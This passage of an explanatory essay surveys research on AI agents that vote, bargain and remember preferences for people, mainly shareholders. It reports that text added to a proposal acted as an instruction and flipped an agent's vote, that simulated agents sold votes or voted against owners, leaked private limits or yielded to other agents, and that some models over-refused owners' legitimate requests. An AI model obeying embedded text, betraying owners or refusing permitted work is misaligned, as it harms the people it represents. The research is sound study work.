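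Hall also changed the proposals while leaving the instructions alone. Rewordings easily swayed a model without ISS's principles, but the ISS agent was much harder to sway. This suggests that a preference document can make an agent steadier as well as more accurate, though Hall reports no figures for this comparison. He did get the ISS agent to change its vote on a request for Disney to report on its diversity programmes. The agent first opposed the request, as ISS had, because the report would interfere with management. It switched to support after Hall added a section claiming that the subject was a priority for institutional investors and that major asset managers had publicly backed the idea.

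Some people would want their agent to take such support into account, and others would want it to consider only what the company would have to do. A document that lists a person's positions on issues doesn't show which the person wants. Hall recommends telling agents to discount claims about who supports a proposal, which seems a sensible default because agents often can't check those claims.

Hall's personal delegate, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, had a summary of his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a dislike of concentrated power. When he tried it on a proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks from its AI systems, the delegate recommended voting against, for reasons he recognised as his own. Text in a proposal can also act as an instruction to the agent, and the delegate switched to voting in favour after Hall added such text.

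Before a vote, a builder can test whether the agent is sensitive to wording by rewriting each proposal several times without changing what it asks for, and counting how often the agent's vote changes. Running the original wording several times shows how much the vote varies without any rewording. If four of the shareholder's forty items turn out to depend on wording, the agent can ask her about those four. Hall wants AI companies to build warnings about such items into their products. He also expects people who draft proposals to test them on popular models. If thousands of investors' agents run on the same model, a phrase that sways one of them could sway most of the others.

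### Thirty agents that could trade votes

The week after the voting test, the Stanford class put the students' agents into a simulated legislature. According to Free Systems, each agent had 100 tokens and could vote, make public statements, and buy or sell votes on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the students most. Every turn, the agent's prompt included the history so far, the current tally, any offers made to it and its remaining tokens. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software enforced the promised vote, whatever the agent wrote later. Students could watch but not intervene.

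One agent sold its vote on every proposal. Another voted against its owner's preferences every time, failed to make any deals and gave no clear reason. The agent that abandoned its owner's main concern didn't explain why either. Many agents paid others that were already voting their way. Since deals were binding, these payments could have protected supporters' votes from later offers, but the students saw no sign that the agents had planned this.

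Pressure may not explain all of this. The agents had matched their owners only 62% of the time in the quiet test. An agent with that match rate gets three votes in a row wrong about 5% of the time (0.38³), so one or two of thirty agents would be expected to do so without any bargaining. The three proposals came from the same survey as the quiet test, so the class could compare each agent's votes in the two settings and count how many changed in the legislature.

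The tokens were also worthless outside the simulation, as Hall and his colleagues point out, so the agents had little reason to spend them carefully.

One agent did trade well, selling its vote on the proposal its owner cared about least and spending the tokens on the other two. The owner said this trade was the part of the exercise closest to what he wanted. Hall and his colleagues acknowledge that it may have been a fluke, because almost none of the agents had the information needed to do this deliberately. The students' documents recorded positions and sometimes reasons, but mostly left out how strongly the student felt about each issue, which trades would be acceptable and what the agent should never give up.

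### Why yes-or-no answers can't settle a trade

Suppose three investors, Ana, Ben and Carla, would all vote against a takeover and for an emissions report. Another agent offers each of their agents the same deal: "Back the takeover, and I'll back the report." Accepting would raise the takeover's chance of passing by 10 percentage points and the report's by 20. If a is how much an investor cares about stopping the takeover and b is how much she cares about passing the report, the deal is worth

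0.20 × b − 0.10 × a.

| Investor | Stopping the takeover (a) | Passing the report (b) | Value of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | +0.4 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | +0.1 |
| Carla | 10 | 2 | −0.6 |

Ana's and Ben's agents should accept, and Carla's should refuse. All three investors have the same yes-or-no answers, so an agent that has only those answers can't tell which investor it represents. Asking which issue matters more wouldn't be enough either, because Ben and Carla would both name the takeover.

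Some commitments can't be expressed as numerical weights. If Ben would never support a takeover that cuts jobs, his agent should refuse the deal even if it guaranteed the report. Stating this rule in a plain sentence is safer than giving job losses a very large weight.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiation between AI agents, shows what a fuller document could look like. One of its prompts gives an invented party 44 points for its preferred option on environmental and noise controls, 26 for its preferred option on workforce transition, and 10 on each of three other issues. It sets a minimum acceptable total of 62 points. The prompt also describes the priorities in words and says that none of the smaller ones is "worth a war".

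The party's minimum is 62 points. The party can give up all three smaller issues and still have 70. But the two worst options on environmental controls are worth 0 and 3 points, and everything else adds up to 56, so no deal that includes either option can reach the minimum. The agent therefore has a fixed limit on its most important issue, although the prompt doesn't state it.

Few shareholders could say offhand that emissions deserve 44 points. They might find it easier to choose between packages, such as one with both the report and the takeover and one with neither. Several such choices would narrow down the weights, much as choices between lotteries narrow down someone's attitude to risk.

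Writing down a limit also creates a risk that the agent may reveal it. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), Li and Shi tested 13 models that acted for one person while talking to someone with different interests. In one example, the agent is asking $15,000 for a used car and knows that the owner would accept $12,000. It can fail her by revealing that figure, or by agreeing to $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave.

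Nine of the models failed their owner in about a fifth of trials or fewer. On new test cases, though, those of the nine that could be scored still revealed something they had been told to withhold in 18% of conversations, and a private limit in 9%. Three other models almost never leaked, but they refused so many of the owner's legitimate requests that they failed in more than half of trials. Adding seven loyalty rules to the prompt didn't remove this trade-off, and neither did further training, since fewer leaks came with more unnecessary refusals. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by phone, so the company has an interest in the subject.

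### Giving way to other agents

The student whose agent abandoned her main concern suspected that she hadn't told it how strongly she felt. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, provide some support for this. They listed beliefs in agents' prompts, each with a strength from 1 to 5, and had the agents debate. The prompts asked agents to revise a belief's strength v according to

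v′ = v + λa,

where a is the force of the argument and λ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's open-mindedness. Stated strengths did affect how much agents resisted opposing arguments. Agents changed position more often when told to be open-minded and when opponents outnumbered them.

The beliefs came from exam questions and ethics cases rather than from real people, and the models were small ones from 2024. The same instruction also affected the models differently. At the two lowest levels of open-mindedness, GPT-4o-mini hardly ever changed its position, while others changed theirs more often. A shareholder who writes "strength 4 out of 5" can't assume that it will have the same effect on every model.

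Other experiments suggest that agents may give way more easily than the people they represent. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that when language models revised their choices during group discussions, they moved more closely with the rest of the group than people did. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), an agent answered questions less accurately when the agents misleading it were more numerous, more capable or more long-winded. Those questions had correct answers, unlike questions about someone's preferences, but an agent that yields to a longer argument when it has the right answer may well also yield when representing its owner's opinion.

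How well an agent holds its position also depends on whether that position is a "yes" or a "no". *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) found that agents strongly resisted abandoning a "yes" on values and opinions, across several models and topics. An agent for someone who opposes a takeover might therefore be easier to talk out of its position than an agent for someone who supports it, so a tester should check both.

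Agents' opinions can also converge when nobody is trying to persuade them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public platform where each agent keeps a document about its owner and joins discussions on the owner's behalf. The average embedding similarity between opinions in a discussion was 0.745 when agents wrote from their stored documents and 0.649 when they had first interviewed their owners about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from stored documents began with the same phrase.

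Agents with longer documents about their owners didn't produce more distinct opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more alike (a correlation of 0.15). Low and colleagues think the model's default view of a topic may be influencing the opinions, which seems likely when a document doesn't cover that topic. But only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views. Some of the similarity could also come from a shared writing style.

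### Which instructions give an agent more influence?

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* measured how an agent's instructions affect what it achieves in a group. The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents for simulated people wrote rules for groups of AI agents. All of them ended at the earliest permitted round because everyone already agreed. In 90% of cases, the simulated person found the rule they most wanted in the final text. But they also found it in 69% of texts by groups in which no agent represented them, so most of this apparent success didn't depend on having an agent.

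The researchers then switched to discussions about dividing a budget among four priorities, where more for one meant less for another. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and payment for the use of personal data. Each agent interviewed its simulated person and then joined a discussion with four other agents. After every round, a separate model called the Policy Writer revised the budget. The researchers randomly varied each agent's instructions across the 5,947 discussions in the main experiment.

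The study measures influence by how similar the final budget is to the one the person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets).

Suppose someone wants 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and the group settles on 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The differences are 20, 0, 10 and 10, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80.

Budgets often resemble each other, so a score of 80 is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 discussions among Google's Gemini models. The final budget scored 75.0 on average against the wishes of a person with an agent in the group, while budgets from other groups on the same topic scored 68.8 against the same person's wishes. Having an agent in the group therefore raised the score by about 6.2 points. The table compares this gain with the effects of the instructions.

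| Change to the agent | Influence in the main experiment | Size of the effect with Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer messages | Higher | +0.36 points per 10 words |
| Less cooperative, on a ten-point scale | Higher | +0.34 per step |
| States the person's preferred percentages | Higher | +2.45 |
| Asks for more than the person wants | Higher, but by less than stating the true figures | +2.12 |
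| Speaks later in each round | Higher | +0.44 per place |
| Argues more analytically | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Different base model | Highest with Claude Opus 5, lowest with Mistral Large | 1.28 between the best and worst |

Some of these effects are large compared with the 6.2-point value of having an agent at all. If the effect of length is steady, going from 5-word to 100-word messages adds 3.4 points, more than half of that value. Two people with the same preferences could get noticeably different results because one of them asked for brief messages. The advantage of longer messages is relative, so it would probably shrink if everyone's agent wrote at length.

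The finding that stating percentages helped is more useful to someone writing a preference document. The Policy Writer had to produce numbers, so an agent that supplied some probably made its owner's wishes easier to follow. Agents that exaggerated did no better than agents that were accurate.

An agent can have little influence and still be faithful to its owner's preferences, because it might argue for them and be outnumbered. It might also give up its position and still get a good result because the others agreed with its owner. The prompts told agents to adjust their position when someone gave a good reason, and the most cooperative setting encouraged them to do so openly. Cooperative agents may have lost some of their influence by following those instructions. A more direct test would ask each agent before and after the discussion what its owner wants. The owners were all simulated too,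 so the results can't show whether real people would have wanted their agents to compromise.

### How 746 people judged their agents

The study's 746 real participants each went through direct discussion, representation by an agent and the single-AI process, in random order and on a different topic each time. Each participant was grouped with four AI agents playing other people. In the single-AI process, the AI read mock interviews with those agents before it wrote the budget.

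Participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on a ten-point scale, the agent 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* reports that the agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire that participants answered after each process, on which the agent scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it (0.26 / 0.38 = 68%). By the same calculation, the agent closed less of the gap on the study's other two satisfaction measures, with 58% for the final side-by-side ratings and 40% for ratings collected during the discussions.

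For fairness, the remaining gap between the agent and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance.

Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said anything they wouldn't have said. Some disagreed, including one who felt the agent "was steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative agents rated being represented more favourably relative to taking part themselves, which suggests that some people wanted a firmer advocate. But perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between having an agent and taking part. People may value taking part for its own sake, so a more accurate agent might not close that gap.

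### Do people notice when their agent bargains badly?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that people often can't tell a good agent from a poor one, which makes these ratings less informative. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers went into the agents' prompts, and the agents then traded with no further input from them. In the market whose deals the employees actually carried out, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

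In two of Anthropic's four runs of the market, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are sizeable against a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

People's ratings hardly reflected this difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals averaged 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, the true share preferring Opus could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, so this comparison doesn't rule out that people can tell the difference. They may also have cared more about which items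 they ended up with than about a few dollars. Still, a seller can compare a price with her own minimum, but she normally can't know what a better agent would have got.

The Stanford class also used Haiku 4.5 for its agents. Some of the agents' poor dealing may therefore have come from the model, and better documents alone might not have fixed it.

Asking for a tougher bargaining style made no clear difference in Project Deal, unlike in the budget discussions. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. The prices a seller gives her agent seem to matter more than the tone she asks it to use.

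## What happens when the person is undecided, changes their mind or finds an error?

Suppose the shareholder's agent votes against a carmaker's plan to seek a public grant for a battery factory, and gives the mistaken reason that she opposes all subsidies. In three past votes she opposed public money for an oil company, a property developer and a supermarket chain, because each could have paid for its own project. The carmaker can't build the factory without the grant, so she would have voted for the plan.

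### Correcting one mistaken belief

If the agent uses a preference document, she can find the line "opposes subsidies" and change it to "opposes subsidies for projects a company could pay for itself". The new line applies from the next vote. But another line, such as "companies should stand on their own feet", may still lead the agent to the old conclusion. The error can also return if software regularly rewrites the document from her record, because the same three votes are still there. The builder should therefore save her correction in the record and have the software copy it word for word into each new version.

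With retrieval, the model may draw the same wrong conclusion from the three votes each time it reads them, so there may be no written sentence to correct. She did cast those votes, so deleting them would remove accurate evidence. Adding a correction is better, but the software may not select it if the old votes share more words with the new proposal. The builder can avoid this by putting corrections in every prompt or attaching this one to each of the three votes.

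She can't correct a personal adapter by editing a line of text either. Discarding it restores the base model exactly, since LoRA never changed the original weights, but also loses everything else the adapter learned about her. She could instead add examples of subsidies she supports and train again. Putting the correction in the prompt is quicker but less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that training on one preference can make a model worse at following the opposite one.

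If her votes helped train a model that many people share, she has no adapter of her own to discard. The surest way to remove her influence would be to retrain the model without her data.

| | Preference document | Retrieval | Personal adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | She and anyone with the file | She and anyone with the record, but each vote uses a different selection | Nobody, though a tester can observe how it votes |
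| Moving to another base model | Paste it in and test again | Keep the record and test again | Train a new adapter from the record |
| Personal data sent with each vote | The whole document | The selected items | None in the prompt, but whoever runs the model needs the adapter |
| What she has to delete | The file, its copies and any logged prompts | The items, the search index, any summaries and logged prompts | The adapter, its copies and the training examples |

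Retrieval usually sends less of her record with each vote than a prompt with the full record would. Over a whole ballot the difference may be small, because retrieving five items for each of forty votes could expose up to 200 items.

### What current assistants let people change

The large AI companies already offer assistants that remember things about their users. Their help pages show that deleting a memory can be complicated even when it is readable text.

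According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may omit details that still influence ChatGPT's answers. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to something but doesn't delete the source. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from the summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, and files, and deal with any connected app that contains it. A saved memory can remain after its chat is deleted. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

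For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and memories to improve its models unless the user turns this off. Deleting a memory later wouldn't undo training that had already used it.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude stores its memory as separate topics, which users can read, edit or delete individually. Deleting a conversation doesn't delete the memories Claude made from it. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects, including politics and religious beliefs. This is sensible for a general assistant but a problem for a voting agent, because the shareholder might discuss subsidies with Claude for months and find that it had saved none of her views. She can turn on a setting for sensitive topics, but Claude won't go back and save what she said earlier.

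Google offers similar controls for Gemini. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a list of saved facts that users can edit, and a label that usually appears when Gemini has used them, though the label is sometimes wrong. Gemini can also draw on apps such as Gmail. As of March 2026, Google's instructions for removing a fact that came from one of these apps were to delete every chat containing it and disconnect the app, since Gemini could otherwise find the fact again in the chats or the app. Deleting an email might take days to affect Gemini's answers.

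Text is easier to move between assistants than an adapter, but some of it can be lost. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt for asking their old assistant to list everything it has stored, word for word where possible. Claude then extracts what it considers the key information and may drop personal details unrelated to work, which could easily include a shareholder's view of subsidies. She would do better to keep her preference document in her own file and give it to each new assistant directly.

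### Does editing the description improve the predictions?

A correction is useful only if it changes the right decisions. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this by letting people edit what a statistical model had inferred about them.

They addressed the kind of problem that caused the subsidies error, where a choice doesn't show which difference between the options mattered. Their method has a language model compare many pairs of options and write reasons for choosing each one, then condenses those reasons into ten dimensions. For films these include emotional depth and humour, and for moral dilemmas they include privacy and respect for tradition. The method then links each dimension to a direction in an embedding model's numerical representation of the options.

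A person's preferences become ten weights, θ, one for each dimension. The probability that she chooses the first of two options is

σ(θ · u),

where u measures how the options differ on the ten dimensions and σ converts any number into a probability.

After each choice, some participants saw what the model had inferred about them on three dimensions. One group could affirm or remove each inference. Another could move it along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The software averaged these responses into a second set of weights, θ̄, and then found the θ that minimised

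(misfit with the choices) + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ̄|².

Here λ keeps the weights small and μ sets how much the edits count. An edit therefore pulls the model towards what the person said without overriding her choices. Suppose the shareholder's votes alone give subsidies a weight of −2, while her correction gives them +1. If we ignore λ and count both equally, the combined weight is −0.5, which still counts against subsidies. If the correction counts three times as much as the votes, the combined weight is (−2 + 3 × 1) / 4 = +0.25, which counts slightly in their favour.

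In the experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. The ten dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows what the edits added. In the last column, a positive number means that people preferred the profile that used their edits.

| Type of edit | Change in accuracy (points) | Preference for the edited profile (six-point scale) |
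|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five-level scale | +2.3 | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, five-level scale | +2.6 | +1.37 |

Editing improved predictions in three of the four cases. In the fourth, people clearly preferred a profile that predicted their choices no better. The shareholder's approval of her document is therefore weak evidence that it will produce the right votes.

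The two columns aren't perfectly comparable. People judged profiles that the software made during the session, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy afterwards using tuned settings. For dilemmas, the original setting had given the edits too much weight. The edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to work from.

These edits went into a fitted model with an adjustable μ. A language model reading an edited document has no such setting, and the lottery experiment showed that models differ in how heavily they weight written instructions.

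The builder therefore has to test each important edit. For the subsidies line, the builder runs the agent with the old and new documents on three groups of proposals. Its votes should change on grants for projects that couldn't happen otherwise. They should stay the same on subsidies for companies that could pay, and on unrelated items such as director elections. As with reworded proposals, the agent needs several runs with each document.

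### When she changes her mind

The line about subsidies was never true. A changed mind is harder to handle, because the old statement was correct when she made it.

Suppose someone wrote in 2024, "I vote against pay packages above $20 million", and in 2026, "High pay is fine if the company has done well." If the software only adds statements, both remain and the agent may follow either. If the new statement overwrites the old one, the person's earlier votes against large packages stay in the record without the rule that explains them, and the agent might treat those votes as exceptions to the new rule.

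Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, keep both statements and label them. Each entry has a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it covers and a status. "Active" means the claim still holds, "superseded" means a later preference has replaced it, and "retracted" means the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. Her two statements might become:

- Opposes pay above $20 million; votes and comment from 2024; all companies; superseded.
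- Accepts high pay after good results; comment from 2026; all companies; active.

Dates matter here because they let the agent match her old votes to her old rule.

Each time a request arrives, a small trained model writes these entries from the user's history. On PersonaMem-v2, which includes changed preferences and requests to forget, two larger models answered 53.7% and 48.4% of questions correctly with these entries. With the best competing short memories, they answered 48.9% and 43.8% correctly. They did best with the full history, at 56.9% and 52.7%.

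The labels themselves contributed little. When Lu and colleagues trained a version without the evidence, scope and status fields, accuracy fell by only 1.3 and 1.9 points. On a second benchmark, where agents placed orders and made bookings, the labels slightly raised the average score but lowered the share of tasks that agents completed in all four attempts, from 17.3% to 13.1% with one model and from 13.6% to 12.8% with the other. The researchers removed all three fields together, so the result doesn't show what marking a preference as superseded does by itself. They also say retracted preferences remain particularly difficult.

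Ordinary accuracy scores can miss the use of outdated preferences. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a score that penalises it:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F)).

P is the share of relevant current facts that an answer includes, F is the share of outdated facts that it avoids, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the number of all facts checked. Suppose a question involves three current facts and one outdated one, and the answer uses all four. The score is 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, whereas a test based only on current facts would give it full marks. This penalty still seems too small for voting, because one outdated rule can decide the vote.

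Uddin and colleagues simulated ten users over periods of up to three months. In the longest version, each user had nearly 2,000 conversations, and 37% of the changes to memory were updates or deletions. The four language models and six memory systems they tested often reused information that the user had since changed or withdrawn, and the memory systems did only marginally better. All six memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, to write their answers. But newer models have similar trouble, and GPT-6 Astra scored low on HorizonBench.

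The shareholder may also change her mind without telling the agent. A builder could interview her again once a year, or after an event such as a new job. None of these studies tests whether repeat interviews keep an agent accurate. The new answers would also need careful interpretation, because people often answer differently without having changed their minds.

Suppose 5% of her views really change in a year, and she gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 89% of the time, as in the earlier example. About 20% of her answers will then differ between interviews where her view hasn't changed, and about 80% where it has. The share of different answers that reflect a real change is

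(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 17%.

Replacing every old answer with the new one would therefore mostly swap one inconsistent answer for another. It would be better to show her both and ask whether she has changed her mind.

An agent can also give different answers to the same question. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), survey respondents answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and switched sides in 8.1% of cases. Simulated people built with existing methods on a Qwen model switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, though nothing about them had changed. The paper's own method lowered this to 7.4%. A builder who sees an agent's vote change from one year to the next should first check whether it also changes from one run to the next.

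### When she has no opinion yet

Some questions will be new to her. Suppose a company asks shareholders to approve moving its legal home from Delaware to Texas, and she has never thought about where companies are incorporated. If the software prompts a language model for a vote, the model will still produce one, along with a plausible reason.

Political theorists have long disagreed about what a representative should do in this position. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. A representative who uses his own judgement in this way is usually called a trustee. The opposing view is that a representative is a delegate, who should carry out instructions.

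One of Burke's arguments applies fairly well to an AI agent. He pointed out that members of Parliament hear debates that distant voters don't, and an agent may have read 80 pages about the move to Texas that the shareholder hasn't opened. His other main argument, that Parliament should serve the whole nation rather than competing local interests, doesn't apply to someone voting her own shares. Burke's voters had also chosen him for his judgement and could replace him, whereas the agent's judgement comes from a model that may be used to vote for thousands of other people.

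If the shareholder has given no instructions, an agent acting as a strict delegate would have to ask or abstain, while one acting as a trustee would decide on the shareholder's behalf. The builder should let the shareholder choose the agent's role, because changing the role alone can change a vote.

If the agent does decide, it may supply the opinion it is supposed to report. Suppose it recommends the move to Texas because "you want companies to keep their costs down", and she finds this reasonable and approves it. The software then saves "supports moves to Texas" as one of her preferences and uses it for the next vote, even though the opinion came from the model. The participants who preferred profiles that predicted their choices no better show how easily this could happen.

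A builder can limit the problem by recording whether each preference is something she said unprompted, a suggestion she approved, or the agent's own inference. The agent can also give her the main arguments on each side before making a recommendation.

In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly discussed investment advisers who vote on behalf of clients (Daly, 2026). Daly directs the investment management division at the SEC, the US securities regulator, but stressed that his remarks didn't necessarily reflect the Commission's views. He said that many advisers use a proxy advisory firm's recommendations as their default votes, and that overriding a default takes effort. An AI recommendation could become a default in the same way.

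Daly was nevertheless enthusiastic about AI. In the transcript published in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026), he described agents that could soon compare hundreds of proxy statements with an adviser's stated values and recommend votes at almost no cost. He added that people would need to review the results, and that AI should enhance human judgement, not replace it. He also said that not voting makes sense in many situations, such as when voting would cost a client more than it is worth. An agent could likewise abstain when the person it represents has no view and the question isn't worth her time.

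### When the agent should ask

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2026 that an agent should ask its owner when it is unsure how she would vote and the question is important. A simple rule makes this more precise. Let p be the probability that the agent's vote is the one she would want, L the loss from a wrong vote and c the cost of asking her. The agent should ask when

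(1 − p) × L > c.

Suppose p = 0.8, L = 10 and c = 1. The expected loss from voting without her is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than the loss of 1 from asking her, so the agent should ask. With these values of L and c, it should vote without asking only if p is at least 0.9. For a routine director election with L = 2, the expected loss at p = 0.8 is 0.4, so the agent should vote without asking.

The rule assumes her answer will be right. If she hasn't thought about the question, her first answer may not be the one she would give after reading about it. Let r be the probability that her answer matches her considered view. Asking then improves the expected result by (r − p) × L. With r = 0.85 in the first example, the gain is 0.5, less than the cost of asking. A short summary of the arguments might raise r enough to make the question worthwhile, but reading it would take more of her time.

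The rule also fails if p is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated agent is right on about 80% of the votes to which it gives a probability of 0.8. Suppose an agent reports 0.95 on ten important votes but is right on only eight. It calculates an expected loss of 0.5 per vote and never asks. Its two mistakes add up to a loss of 20, while asking about all ten votes would have meant a loss of 10. An agent with the opposite fault, reporting 0.8 when it is right 95% of the time, would ask about all ten and lose 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5.

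The lottery experiment gives a rough idea of how often an agent would have to ask. When Ellis and Huang's two agents agreed, they were right about 80% of the time, and when they disagreed, the better one was right about 56% of the time. By the rule, an agent should ask about disagreements when a wrong choice would be more than 2.3 times as bad as asking. When it would be more than five times as bad, the agent should ask even if the two predictions agree, so at that level of accuracy it would have to ask about every important decision.

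Checking calibration requires scoring the probabilities themselves. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) does this for survey answers, treating a model's probabilities as forecasts of what each person will say. It uses a proper scoring rule, under which reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a correct vote counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An agent that is right 80% of the time has an expected score of 0.16 if it reports 0.8, and 0.18 if it reports 0.95.

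The paper also compares the model's forecasts with how often other respondents gave each answer, and with a regression that uses the same information about the person. These comparisons matter because an agent can be well calibrated without any information about its owner. If 80% of shareholders support a type of proposal, an agent that always reports a 0.8 chance of support will be well calibrated across shareholders, but it can't identify which of them will object.

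Running the agent several times and counting its votes is also an unreliable way to estimate p, since the agent can make the same mistake every time.

Calibration is also hard to check for one person. It takes about 61 votes marked 0.8 to estimate, to within 10 points, how often such votes are right. A company could combine results from many users, but good average calibration could hide overconfidence about people with unusual views. And if the shareholder gives feedback only when the agent is unsure, the agent can't learn how often its confident votes are wrong, so it should occasionally ask her about those too.
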